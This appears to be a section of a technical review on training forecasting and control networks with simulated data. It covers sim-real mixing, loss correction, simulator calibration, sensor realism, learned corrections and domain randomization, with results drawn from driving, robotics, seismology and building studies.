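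### Road driving: useless alone, useful in a mixture

Simulated data can improve a model when added to real training data, even if it is useless as the only training data. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded 32 km of driving through a motorway construction site in Germany and built a simulated counterpart with 24 work-zone scenarios. They trained two planners, UniAD and VAD, which use camera and laser-scanner data to predict the car's path over the next two seconds. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions on real test drives.

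| Planner and conditions | Real only | Simulation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, day | 0.74 | 7.57 | 0.66 |
| UniAD, night | 0.90 | 8.13 | 0.84 |
| VAD, day | 0.62 | 8.32 | 0.53 |
| VAD, night | 0.94 | 9.33 | 0.83 |

The planners trained only on simulation had 9 to 13 times the error of those trained on real drives. Adding the same kind of simulated data to the real set lowered the error by 7% to 15% in all four cases. The share of frames in which the planned path hit an obstacle also fell by 18% to 45%.

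Xie and colleagues kept one in eight simulated frames from each scenario before adding them to the real data, so that every road layout remained in the training set without the simulated frames overwhelming the real ones. They do not report results for other proportions.

The contrast probably arose because the planners learned from the real drives how real camera images and laser scans look, while the simulation added road layouts missing from the recordings. The evidence is limited because the test set contains only about five short stretches of road by day and five by night, from the same construction site as the training data. Xie and colleagues also do not report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

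Predicting a car's path is close to forecasting, because the score compares predicted with recorded positions. But most of the difficulty lies in interpreting images, which a forecaster of temperatures or pressures does not have to do, so the size of the gain is unlikely to carry over. More generally, a bad score from training only on simulations does not rule out a gain from mixing simulated and real data, just as it did not rule out a gain from fine-tuning on the lake data.

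*Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (2026) fine-tuned a model that predicts a vehicle's movements so that a controller can follow a path. One version was trained only on real driving data, and the other was also trained on simulated runs matched to each terrain. At 6 metres per second, where the tyres slip a lot, the vehicle strayed 17% to 46% less from the intended path with the second version in all four test conditions. At moderate speeds, the version trained only on real data remained competitive. Real data on heavy slip are hard to collect safely, so the simulated runs filled a gap in the real training set.

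More real data does not always shrink the benefit of adding simulated data. In *SimScale* (2025), simulated driving scenes raised one planner's driving score by 22.4% when the real training set had 10,000 scenes, and the gains did not noticeably narrow as the real set grew to 100,000. *SimScale* generated its simulated scenes from the real ones and kept the ratio constant, so every new real scene also brought new simulated ones. A simulator with a fixed set of scenarios would not have that advantage. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the tank calculation, in which a simulator adds as much as a fixed number of real readings.

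### Robot pushing: the gap varied on purpose

Wei and colleagues studied mixing real and simulated data under more controlled conditions. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. The network received camera images and the arm's position, and predicted where the arm should move next. The real data were 10, 50 or 150 demonstrations by a person steering the robot remotely, and the simulated data were 500 or 2,000 demonstrations by a planning program.

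With 10 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials when trained on real data alone and in 14 when trained on the best mixture of real and simulated data. With 50 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised successes from 10 to 19. With 150, training on real data alone already gave success in every trial, so adding simulated data could not improve the score. The results for the best mixture are slightly optimistic because the same trials were used to choose it, but with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture tested did better than real data alone.

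Results depended strongly on α when there were only 10 real demonstrations. Even a small share of real data made a large difference compared with none. The choice of α mattered less with larger simulated sets.

#### A different winner from the water flows

Wei and colleagues also tried pretraining on simulation and then fine-tuning on the real demonstrations. This did worse than training on the mixed data, whereas Rautela and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Fine-tuning the network trained on mixed data did not consistently help.

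The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Wei and colleagues had very few real examples and searched for the best α, while Rautela and colleagues used the full real training set and fixed α at 0.5. Robots also reach positions that the real demonstrations do not include, and a network trained on mixed data continues to train on simulated examples of those positions until the end. Fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations can overwrite what a network learned from such examples. If this is the reason, a forecaster with few real readings and varied operating conditions has more to gain from mixing than one with a long, representative record.

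#### A second simulator in place of reality

Real trials are slow, and the laws of physics can't be changed in a laboratory, so Wei and colleagues repeated the work with a second, more detailed simulator in place of the real robot. This let them run 200 trials per network and change one difference at a time. They varied the object colours, the camera position, the block's centre of mass, the target position and the shape of the object in the first simulator.

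Larger differences between the simulated and real data generally reduced success. Errors in the physics and in the task reduced it most, and a constant shift in colour reduced it least. Eliminating the physics difference improved performance by 15.5% compared with the smallest physics difference tested. Enlarging an existing physics error had less effect than introducing one.

Unexpectedly, giving the two simulators identical images made the mixed network slightly worse when the simulators obeyed different physics, though it helped when the physics was the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that the network has to tell the two sources apart when they require different actions. They tested this by adding an input that labels the source of each example, which restored the lost performance.

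The formula for the best mixed forecast predicts the same behaviour. The network can learn separate answers for simulated and real windows that look different, but it has to average when they look identical and continue differently. Adding realistic noise to a simulation with wrong physics could make forecasts worse, because the noise hides the differences that let the network tell the two sources apart. A simple precaution is to add an input that is 0 for simulated windows and 1 for real ones, so it is always 1 in operation. None of these studies tested such a label on sensor forecasts.

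Representing simulated and real inputs completely separately would also be a mistake, because the network would then learn nothing about reality from the simulated data. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found that changing the mixing ratio also changes how similarly a network represents the two kinds of input, and that forcing the representations apart lowered performance. A good network trained on both sources apparently uses mostly the same features for both but keeps enough information to tell them apart.

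#### How much a simulated example is worth

Wei and colleagues also measured the squared error of the predicted movements on new data from the second simulator. For *S* simulated and *T* target demonstrations it followed

$$\text{error} \propto S^{-0.285}\,T^{-0.587}$$

Increasing the number of simulated demonstrations tenfold lowered the error about as much as tripling the number of target demonstrations. If the simulator is biased, adding simulated data cannot keep lowering the error, and the error did begin to level off at the largest simulated sets, while the success rate levelled off too. Wei and colleagues suggest that once the simulated data have filled the gaps in the target data, adding more helps little.

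These exponents come from one task and one pair of simulators. An engineer can fit the same kind of curve to a forecaster by training it with, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 simulated runs. If the error on real validation data has stopped falling as runs are added, generating more from the same simulator is wasted effort.

### Correcting the loss for the simulator's error

Instead of choosing a compromise weight, a researcher can estimate the simulator's error and subtract it from the loss. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*, review one such method, prediction-powered inference, for training on simulated radio networks. In its general form, the loss is

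$$L = L_{sim}(\text{many cases}) + \big[L_{real}(\text{measured cases}) - L_{sim}(\text{the same cases, simulated})\big]$$

The bracketed term estimates the error in the simulated loss, using cases that have both a measurement and a simulation. If the measured cases are typical of the rest, the corrected loss equals the real loss on average, so the simulated runs no longer add bias.

The correction is noisy because it depends on a few measured cases. It helps only if the simulator's loss rises and falls with the real loss from case to case. If the two are unrelated, the correction adds more noise than the simulations remove, and training on the real data alone would be better. The method also requires a simulation of every measured case, with matching starting conditions and inputs. RealPDEBench has such pairs, so it could be used to test whether the corrected loss avoids the harm that equal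 mixing caused on the moving cylinders.

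## More accurate simulators

Besides correcting the loss, researchers can bring the simulator's output closer to real readings. They can calibrate its parameters against measurements, add realistic sensor effects, or train a network on real data to correct its errors. All of these methods need some real data, and none guarantees better forecasts.

### Calibration by least squares

To calibrate a simulator, an engineer runs it with a first guess at the parameters, compares the output with a real record, adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference, and repeats until the match stops improving. If *z*ᵢ is the real reading at time *t*ᵢ and η(*t*ᵢ, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ, least squares chooses the θ that minimizes

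$$\sum_i \big(z_i - \eta(t_i,\theta)\big)^2$$

When a simulator's equations are right and only one parameter value is wrong, as with the part that cools faster than any simulated one, a single measured curve can be enough to correct it. That curve has to come from the training period because, as in the tokamak study, the simulations must not draw on test data.

When a simulator has many parameters, a close match to measurements is weak evidence that the parameter values are right. Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, tested this on a simulator of one vertical column of the atmosphere. They ran it with known values of 31 parameters and treated the output as measurements. They then tried to recover the values from 100 or 500 other runs, plus 10,000 approximate runs from a fast statistical substitute for the simulator.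 The same program produced both sides of the comparison, so there was no structural error or sensor noise.

The best runs matched the target almost perfectly, but their parameters were off by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 on a normalized scale. If the errors were normalized by the width of each parameter's range, random guesses would do about as well. Each search got only two or three parameters right, and different ones each time. Neither longer records nor more runs solved the problem, which modellers call equifinality.

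Equifinality is harmless for forecasting as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a part loses *H* watts per degree above room temperature and needs *C* joules to warm by one degree. Its cooling curve depends only on *H*/*C*, so *H* = 3 with *C* = 1,200 gives the same curve as *H* = 6 with *C* = 2,400, and a network trained on either simulation would forecast cooling equally well. But if someone attaches a 60-watt heater to the part in a room at 20 °C, the part settles at 40 °C with the first pair of values and at 30 °C with the second.

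### Simulation-based inference

A researcher can estimate how probable each set of parameters is instead of choosing one best set. In simulation-based inference, the researcher draws many parameter sets from a plausible range, simulates a record for each, and trains a network to turn a record into a probability distribution over the parameters. The researcher then applies the network to the real record. Jang and colleagues' wind-tunnel network was of this kind. For forecasting, the researcher can generate training data from many parameter sets drawn from the resulting distribution, so that parameters the measurements cannot determine still vary in the simulations.

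Paul and Proistosescu used a related Bayesian method on their atmosphere simulator. It recovered the nine most influential parameters with an average error of 0.1 to 0.2, about half that of the best-match searches. It could not recover parameters that barely affect the output, and it gave a confident but wrong estimate for at least one parameter that does affect the output.

These methods are most fragile when the simulator is wrong. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that the networks can behave erratically on real records outside the range of the simulated ones. According to *MA-SBI* (2026), even small simulator errors can make the estimated distribution collapse on real benchmarks. Several remedies learn the mismatch from real records whose true parameters are known, but few plants have such records.

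A simulator can also fit the measurements perfectly and still give a wrong estimate of the quantity of interest. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* gives the example of a simulator that adds a fixed offset to that quantity. The fitted value is then wrong by exactly that offset, however many measurements there are. Forecasts of the same sensor are unaffected, because the error in the fitted value cancels the simulator's offset.

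### Parameters that absorb structural error

When a process is missing from the equations, calibration changes the parameters to make up for it. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the example of an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator computes the temperature rise as θ₁*t*·exp(−θ₂*t*), while the real rise is 10*t*(1 + *t*²/10)^−1.5. The two curves have similar shapes, but no parameter values make them equal. O'Hagan fitted the simulator to 91 noisy readings from each of three periods.

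| Period used for fitting | Initial heating rate | Time of peak | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 14.8 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| True value | 10 | 2.2 | 12.2 |

A simulator calibrated on the earliest readings matches them well, but its simulated temperature keeps rising for more than twice as long as the real object's. A network trained on its output would learn to forecast a peak that is too late and too high. Calibrating on the longest period gives the most accurate peak but the least accurate heating rate, because the fitted parameter partly compensates for the error in the equation.

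More data make the wrong value look more certain. In O'Hagan's other example, an ideal machine turns each unit of effort into 0.65 units of work, but friction reduces the real output by more as effort grows. Fitting a straight line at efforts between 2 and 6 puts this 0.65 at 0.533 from 11 readings, with a standard deviation of 0.023, and at 0.528 from 91 readings, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

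The standard remedy, which Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001, adds an unknown error function δ to the model:

$$z_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *x* stands for the conditions of a measurement, such as time or effort, and ε is sensor noise. With enough data, this model predicts accurately within the measured range. But for any θ, some δ makes the sum of the simulator output and δ match reality exactly, so the data alone cannot determine θ and δ separately. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the initial assumptions about δ can keep affecting the parameter estimates no matter how much data is collected. Far outside the measured range, δ is unknown and the prediction falls back on the calibrated simulator.

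Knowledge about the error can break this tie. An engineer knows that the machine's friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow with effort. In a 2014 paper on the same machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter values only when they made realistic assumptions of this kind.

The choice of calibration method can matter a lot under new conditions. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) predicted how much light the mirrors in chip-making machines reflect after heating. They had 100 measurements at 250 to 500 °C, calibrated a simplified simulator on those up to 400 °C and tested it on the hotter ones. Their own method had an RMSE of 0.011, on a reflectance that is at most 0.68 in the simulator. Three others had RMSEs between 0.023 and 0.030. The fifth, from a family of methods that look for the parameters with the closest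 match over the calibration range, had an RMSE of 0.113. Its parameter estimates looked precise, yet none of its 90% intervals contained the measured value.

Li and Xiong's method assumes that, at the true parameter values, the simulator's error averages zero over two chosen temperature bands. Nobody can check this assumption on the mirrors, although the method stayed accurate in tests on invented functions where the assumption was wrong. The mirror result also comes from a single comparison, on data that the researchers altered for confidentiality.

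### More realistic sensors

A better observation model applies the sensor's effects to the simulated state in the order they occur. For a slow digital thermometer, the engineer smooths the simulated temperature with the sensor's time constant, samples it at the plant's logging interval, adds noise and rounds to the displayed precision. The engineer can measure the time constant by moving the thermometer suddenly from cold water to hot, and the noise by recording at a steady temperature. The engineer can also copy the gaps in the real log onto the simulated series and blank out any channel the plant does not record.

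The lag has to affect the simulated future readings as well as the past ones, because the real sensor readings the network will forecast are lagged too. Random noise in the future readings is optional. No network can predict it, so leaving it out makes training steadier without changing the best forecast.

In *Sensoformer* (January 2026), Jia, Zhang and Li measured how much each kind of realism helps. Their network infers an earthquake's magnitude, fault orientation and slip direction from the ground motion recorded at a set of seismic stations, which is not a forecasting task. They trained it on 100,000 simulated earthquakes, fine-tuned it on about 1,700 real ones from Southern California and tested it on others from the same catalogue.

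The simulated recordings had four kinds of distortion:

- **Noise.** Jia and colleagues added background noise from more than 50,000 real recordings made just before earthquakes.
- **Waveform distortion.** They shifted arrival times by up to 8%, rescaled the waves and added a decaying tail to imitate scattering in the ground.
- **Missing stations.** They randomly dropped stations until 30 to 50 remained.
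- **Earth structure.** They computed the waves with 17 different models of the rock layers, which is closer to widening the simulated parameters than to adding realism.

They then repeated the training without each of these in turn. The error is the angle between the inferred and catalogued fault mechanisms.

| Simulated training data | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| All four distortions | 23.9° | 19.7° |
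| White noise instead of recorded noise | 29.7° | 22.1° |
| No waveform distortion | 28.3° | 21.3° |
| No missing stations | 27.7° | 20.4° |
| No variation in Earth structure | 27.4° | 20.0° |

Removing any one of the four distortions raised the mean error by 15% to 24%. The median error rose by only 2% to 12%, so the distortions mostly prevented large mistakes on a minority of earthquakes. Noise and waveform distortion mattered most, but the differences between the four are small, and Jia and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

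The mean error on new simulated earthquakes was 6.6°, so a large gap in error between simulated and real earthquakes remained even with all four distortions. Some of that gap comes from the catalogue, because human analysts disagree about real earthquakes by about as much as the network's median error. The study did not include a network trained only on the real earthquakes, so it is unclear whether the simulations helped.

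On the tokamak, by contrast, realistic noise helped before fine-tuning and hardly mattered afterwards. One possible reason is that Jia and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate 100 times lower than in pretraining, which limits how much the network can learn about real noise at that stage. Recorded ground noise is also more complicated than the random noise added to the magnetic probes. If the low learning rate explains the difference, a realistic observation model matters most when researchers fine-tune lightly or not at all.

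Modelling the sensor more accurately cannot correct errors in the simulated physics. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their network may fail in regions whose geology is unlike any in the simulations.

### Learning the simulator's error

When nobody knows which process is missing, a network can learn the simulator's error from real data. In the simplest version, the forecast for the next time step is

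$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f_{phys}(x_t) + g(x_t)$$

where *f*_phys is the simulator and *g* is a network trained on the difference between its one-step predictions and the measurements. The corrected simulator can make forecasts itself or generate training data for another network.

The *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025) tested this approach by predicting a tiny drone's flight several steps ahead. A physical model gave the best predictions of position and velocity, both alone and with a learned correction, while recurrent and feed-forward networks without the physics did worse. The physical model's good results on its own suggest that most of the benefit came from the physics and that the correction added little.

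Corrections can also make a simulator unstable, because a small bias in *g* affects every later step. *Marinarium* (2026), which describes a test facility for marine and space robots, reports corrected simulations over about 24 minutes of operation. The correction worked well in one example and became unstable in another.

### Translating simulated data into realistic data

A correction such as *g* has to predict the error from what the sensors have recorded, so it fails when the cause can't be inferred from those recordings. Suppose a four-legged robot carries a box with a loose ball inside. The same posture and motor command can lead to different movements, depending on where the ball is. A network that minimizes squared error predicts the average of these movements, which may itself never occur.

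*World Translation* (Yao, Chang and Chen, 2026) uses the simulator to supply the hidden part. An encoder compresses a simulated step, including its outcome, into a short code. A second network translates the code from the simulated style to the real one, and a decoder reconstructs the next reading as the real robot would have produced it.

Nobody can make the ball move identically in simulation and reality, so the translator trains on unmatched simulated and real steps. One training requirement is that a code translated to the real style and back should return to its starting value. When Yao and colleagues removed this requirement, the prediction error on a robot arm rose from 0.40 to 0.68.

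The World Translation experiments measured accuracy between two simulators with different masses, friction and motor settings, with the second standing in for reality. For the robot with the ball, World Translation had a mean squared error of 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a recurrent network that used past readings. The largest improvements were in tasks with strong hidden influences. But World Translation receives a simulated step that already includes the ball's effect, while the recurrent network has to predict that effect from past readings. This advantage is fair when generating training data, but it means the lower error is not evidence of better forecasts of an unknown future. In rollouts, World Translation had the lowest error for about 30 steps, and then its errors accumulated.

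Yao and colleagues also tested translation on a real robot. They used 20 minutes of real data to translate the simulation, then continued training the robot's controller on the translated version. The error in following turning commands fell from 0.248 to 0.179 radians per second. This test measured control rather than prediction, and it did not compare translation with a simpler learned correction. They also note that translation cannot recover a physical effect that is absent from the simulator.

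Most work on translating simulated sensor series into realistic ones aims to classify damage rather than forecast readings. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes a method that feeds simulated bearing vibrations into a generator network, while a second network learns to distinguish the output from real vibrations. This trains the generator to produce more realistic signals, which then help train a fault detector. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025) reviews similar translation methods for the vibrations of bridges and other structures. *Domain Translation of a Soft Robotic Arm* (2025) calls this kind of unpaired translation relatively underexplored for time series.

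### Does a correction need less real data?

The main objection to learned corrections is that they need real data, and the simulator was used because real data was scarce. If there is enough real data to learn the simulator's error, a baseline trained from scratch on that data may already be good enough.

The simulator's error may be simpler than the whole system, so a model could need fewer real examples to learn it. Suppose the quantity to learn changes by at most *L* for each unit of input, and the real examples are spaced a distance *h* apart. Copying the nearest example then gives an error of at most *Lh*/2. If the simulator's error changes ten times more slowly than the system, examples ten times further apart give the same bound. That requires a tenth as many examples with one input and a hundredth as many with two.

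*Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (Liang, Long and Li, 2025) proves theorems of this kind for neural networks and tests them on vehicle trajectories. Learning a physics model's error gave more accurate predictions than using a neural network alone, even with significantly fewer training examples. Simpler corrections, such as the slope and offset that Wang and colleagues fitted to four weeks of warehouse arrivals, need even fewer examples.

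The advantage disappears when the error is no smoother than the system. In the earlier example of a tank whose heater is missing from the simulator, the next real temperature rises by 0.9 °C for each degree the current temperature is above about 53 °C, and is constant below that. The simulator's error is zero above 53 °C and changes by 0.9 °C per degree below it. The error is as steep as the system, so smoothness gives no reason to expect it to be easier to learn.

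Liang and colleagues use the physics model to make the forecast, so their result does not show that a network trained on corrected simulations would do as well. The translated flame simulations in RealPDEBench are closer to that case, and a U-Net trained only on them was clearly less accurate than one trained on the measurements.

A correction is also least reliable where the simulator is most useful, in conditions missing from the real record, such as a rare fault or an untried setting. The correction has to extrapolate to these conditions, as O'Hagan's error function does. Corrections are therefore most promising when the simulator's error is much the same in all conditions, as when the equations omit a constant heat loss.

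### Realistic data and useful data

A simulated series can look more realistic without being better for training a forecaster. For example, reversing a series in time leaves its histogram and power spectrum unchanged. Reversed cooling curves would therefore match the real ones perfectly on both statistics, but a network trained on them would learn that hot parts get hotter on their own.

Studies of learned generators, which imitate real data without a physical model, report milder versions of this problem. *MarathonTS* (2026) notes that a synthetic series can have the right distribution of values but the wrong timing and clustering of rare events. *Seq2Synth* (2026) found that synthetic data often supported classification, but that current generators less reliably preserve the fine dynamics needed for forecasting. The bearing and bridge results may therefore not carry over to forecasting,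 since their translated signals only had to preserve signs of damage.

*Signal or Noise?* (2026), a large comparison of generators for sensor signals, found that synthetic signals improved downstream tasks when real data were scarce. A physics simulator has an advantage over these generators because its equations determine what follows each state. Translating its output to look like real sensor data can damage that relation, because a network trained only to recognize realistic signals does not check whether the right future follows a given past.

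## Wider ranges of simulated parameters

Calibration and learned corrections need real data. An engineer with very few measurements can instead run many simulations, drawing the parameter values for each run from deliberately wide ranges. Roboticists call this domain randomization. The real system only has to behave like one of the simulated ones, so the engineer does not need to know which parameter values are right.

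*Physical AI* defines the goal for a robot controller as the highest average reward over all the simulated settings. For a forecaster, the equivalent is the lowest average error:

$$\min_\theta \; E_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\,\text{error of network } \theta \text{ on series simulated with parameters } \xi\,\big]$$

The researcher chooses the distribution p(ξ), so this method moves the difficulty from finding the right ξ to choosing a range that contains it.

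### Inferring the parameter from the window

If the researcher in the cooling example draws *k* from 0.02 to 0.30 per minute instead of 0.05 to 0.10, the range includes the real part's 0.15, and the training data contain sequences close to the real readings of 80, 71.6 and 64.4 °C. The network is not given *k*, but it can be inferred from the readings, because the part loses 14% of its excess over room temperature every minute. A network that has learned to estimate this percentage and apply it to later minutes correctly forecasts 33.4 °C for minute ten. The forecast from the network trained on the narrow range was 3.8 °C too high.

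The wide range also changes which forecasting rule the network learns. In the tank example, rule A assumes a particular heat-loss rate, while rule B infers the rate. Both rules fit simulations that all use the rate rule A assumes. If the rate varies from run to run, rule A is wrong on most of the training data, so training favours something like rule B.

This works only if the parameter stays the same from the input window through the forecast. *Physical AI* recommends redrawing each parameter on the timescale at which it varies in reality. Sensor noise should change with every reading, while a part's cooling rate should stay fixed for a whole run. If the simulator redrew the cooling rate every minute, past temperature drops would contain no information about future ones, and the network would learn to ignore them.

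Some researchers estimate the physical parameters explicitly. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) compares a robot controller trained with ordinary domain randomization to one that also receives such an estimate. A second network produces the estimate from recent observations and is trained using the true values, which are known in simulation.

### The price of a wide range

When the window contains too little information to identify the system, the forecast with the lowest squared error is an average over all the systems that fit. For example, if the only reading is the starting temperature of 80 °C, which is the same for every part, a network trained on the wide range forecasts 36.5 °C for minute ten. Over a longer horizon, its forecast matches no simulated part, because it falls as if *k* were 0.16 over the first minute, 0.13 over the first ten minutes and 0.09 over the first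 thirty.

The table shows how much widening the range increases forecast error when the original range was correct. It gives the typical error in °C at minute ten for parts with a true *k* between 0.05 and 0.10, assuming each network makes the best possible forecast for its training range. The starting temperature is exact, and each later reading has a random error of about 1 °C.

| What the network receives | Trained on *k* = 0.05–0.10 | Trained on *k* = 0.02–0.30 |
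|---|---|---|
| Starting temperature only | 4.1 | 12.8 |
| Start and one later reading | about 3 | about 5 |
| Start and five later readings | about 0.8 | about 0.9 |

With five readings, the wide range adds almost no error, and it protects against a part that cools at a rate of 0.15. With no readings, it triples the error. The best range therefore depends on the look-back window and the sensor as well as on how uncertain the parameters are.

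Wide ranges also spread the simulated data more thinly. The new range of *k* is 5.6 times as wide as the old one. If the researcher widened the ranges of six parameters by the same factor, only one run in about 31,000 would fall inside all six original ranges. A training set of 10,000 runs would probably contain no such runs.

Robot experiments show a similar trade-off. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two controllers to balance a pole on a simulated drone. One always trained with the same drone. For the other, the drone's mass, inertia and motor response changed by up to 10% in either direction after every ten attempts. The second controller earned a slightly lower average reward during training (398 against 428), though the difference is small compared with the spread between attempts. On 1,000 new simulated attempts with varied drones, it earned 643 against the first controller's 440. *Can Context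 Bridge the Reality Gap?* describes robot experiments in which varying the camera position helped transfer to real hardware, but too much variation hindered it.

### Choosing the range

*Physical AI* describes automatic domain randomization, which sets the ranges during training by starting narrow and widening each one when the controller performs well enough within it. A forecaster could be trained the same way, widening a range when error on held-out simulations is low enough. This method finds how much variation the network can handle, but it uses no information about the real system's parameter values.

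The opposite approach uses a little real data to narrow the range. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) does this for a robot that handles flexible, rope-like objects. The researchers train a controller on a broad range, run it once on the real robot, and use simulation-based inference to estimate which parameter values fit that trial. They then retrain on values drawn from the estimate. The retrained controller is specialized for one real object, whereas a controller trained on the broad range has to identify the object's properties each time. This approach suits a monitored machine with a few recorded runs better than a product sold to hundreds of unknown sites.

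### What no range of *k* supplies

Widening a parameter's range cannot add a process that is missing from the equations. For the part on the water-cooled plate, the long-range forecast of a network trained on the wide range is still 3.3 °C too warm.

A wider range can even increase the error caused by a process missing from the simulation. The slow thermometer's first two readings look like those of a part with *k* = 0.03, which is inside the wide range. The network trained on that range forecasts 64 °C for minute ten, 25 °C above what the thermometer will read. The narrow-range network's forecast was only 18 °C too high, because its training range excluded cooling slow enough to match the lagging readings.

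The remedy is to vary the processes that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. If the simulator includes a sensor lag drawn between zero and five minutes, the simulated data will cover the slow thermometer's readings. Jia and colleagues varied the wave physics in their simulated earthquakes, a method they call physics-structured domain randomization. But researchers can vary only the processes they think of, so they won't vary the temperature of a cooling plate they don't know is there.

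### Expert augmentation

A hybrid model combines a physical equation with a learned correction, like the corrected simulators in the previous section. A second network, the encoder, estimates the equation's parameters from the recent readings. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that such models often forecast poorly outside their training conditions, even though the equation remains valid there. The encoder has learned only from the training data, so it estimates the wrong parameters for an unfamiliar system.

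Their remedy applies domain randomization to the hybrid model itself:

1. Train the hybrid model on the available data.
2. Use the encoder to estimate the unmodelled part, such as the friction, for each training example.
3. Keep that estimate, but draw new values for the equation's parameters from a wider range, and let the hybrid model generate the series that would result.
4. Freeze the learned correction and fine-tune the encoder on the original and generated series together, with the drawn parameter values as additional targets.

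The generated series include the friction that the network learned from data, which a plain simulator would leave out. This partly solves the structural-error problem, but only if the learned correction stays accurate in the new conditions, which Wehenkel and colleagues say they cannot guarantee in general.

Wehenkel and colleagues first tested the method on simulated systems, using two existing hybrid models, APHYNITY and HVAE. In the pendulum test, the equation had no friction term, and the pendulums had natural frequencies between 1.5 and 3.1 in training but between 0.5 and 1.5 in testing. Augmentation with frequencies from 0.5 to 3.5 cut the squared forecast error on the test pendulums by a factor of roughly 11 for APHYNITY and 7 for HVAE. For a chemical reaction spreading over a surface, the factors were about 50 for APHYNITY and 80 for HVAE. For an electrical circuit, APHYNITY's error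 fell by about 40% and HVAE's did not improve. They think the circuit's parameters are hard to determine from its readings, which is the same problem as the uninformative window.

#### The double pendulum

The test on real measurements used 21 videos of a double pendulum, a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. Each video lasts about 40 seconds, and the pendulum loses energy throughout. Wehenkel and colleagues cut the videos into 200-millisecond pieces. They trained on the last 16 seconds of each video and tested on the first 12, when the arms swing faster. The known physics was the equation for a frictionless double pendulum with the measured arm lengths. The encoder estimated each arm's starting speed from the first 100 milliseconds of a piece, with some of the second arm's positions hidden. The model then predicted the positions over all 200 milliseconds.

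Augmentation lowered APHYNITY's error on both the validation and test pieces, and reduced the error of its speed estimates on the fast swings by up to half. The augmented model was also more accurate than either the frictionless equation alone or a network without physics. HVAE became numerically unstable during training, so Wehenkel and colleagues had to augment an earlier version of it, which performed better than the original HVAE.

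This is good evidence that sampling new values can help on real sensor data, but the test is mild. The training and test data differ in starting speed but come from the same pendulum, with the same length and friction. Half of the scored interval lies within the 100 milliseconds that the encoder observes. Wehenkel and colleagues also chose the range of speeds by looking at a plot that included the test data. An engineer preparing for conditions that have never occurred would have to guess the range.

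They mention the same trade-off as in the cooling example. If the range misses the test conditions, the benefit disappears, and if it is too broad, the network uses capacity on systems it will never be used on. Training error rose slightly in some of their tests. The method also requires few enough parameters for the simulations to cover the range densely.

### 450 simulated houses

Wide ranges suit buildings because every house has different walls, windows and weather. *GenTL* (Raisch, Goebel and colleagues, 2025) simulated a year in each of 450 single-family houses, combining five levels of wall insulation, three heat capacities, two window sizes, three floor areas and the weather of five European cities. It pretrained one recurrent network on all 450 years, then fine-tuned it on 30 days of data from a new house to forecast the indoor temperature over the next four hours. For comparison,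 it also pretrained other networks on a single house each and fine-tuned them the same way.

The network pretrained on all 450 houses had a 42.1% lower RMSE on average than networks pretrained on one house. At worst, its error was 0.58 times that of persistence, which repeats the last temperature. Networks pretrained on one house were less accurate than persistence in 64 of 500 random pairs of source and target houses. The best single source house also differed from target to target, and pretraining on a wide range of houses removed the need to choose one.

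All 144 target houses were also simulated with the same program, using parameter values inside the source range and weather from three other cities. Raisch and colleagues describe the targets as in-distribution and explain that they know of no suitable measurements from a varied set of real houses. The 42.1% gain therefore comes from transfer between simulated buildings and does not show how well the models would transfer to real ones.

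Some of the general network's gain may come from the amount of data, since it had 450 house-years and each single-house network had only two. Raisch and colleagues could have separated this effect from that of the wider ranges by training a network on many more years of one house. They found that sampling the ranges more finely and adding cities brought only marginal improvements, which suggests that 450 houses already covered the range. They also kept the version of each fine-tuned network with the lowest test error, so the reported errors are all somewhat too low.

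#### Which source houses transfer

In *BuilDa*, Krug, Raisch and colleagues (2025) published a program for generating such data and used it to test which building properties matter. They varied wall insulation, wall heat capacity and floor area over three values each, and pretrained a separate network on each of the 27 resulting source houses. They then fine-tuned each network on 30 days of January data from one target house near the edge of the range, with very well insulated, heavy walls and a large floor, and used it to forecast the next hour's temperature for the rest of the year.

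A network trained from scratch on the 30 days of data had an RMSE of 1.03, while the fine-tuned networks had RMSEs between 0.05 and 0.16. The best one was pretrained on the source house most like the target. The worst was pretrained on a house with the same heat capacity and floor area as the best source but the poorest insulation, so changing insulation alone tripled the error. Heat capacity and floor area had much weaker effects. For a simulator with many parameters, this suggests first widening the ranges of the few that control the behaviour of the forecast quantity.

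The target house was again a simulation, and all 28 houses had the same Munich weather. The pretrained networks had therefore already trained on the summer in which Krug and colleagues tested them, while the network trained from scratch had only January data. That probably explains much of the large gap between them. Dou and Zhang tested on a real Montreal building that was quite different from the simulated office, and there pretraining improved the best network by only 10 to 12%.

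### Physics foundation models outside their training range

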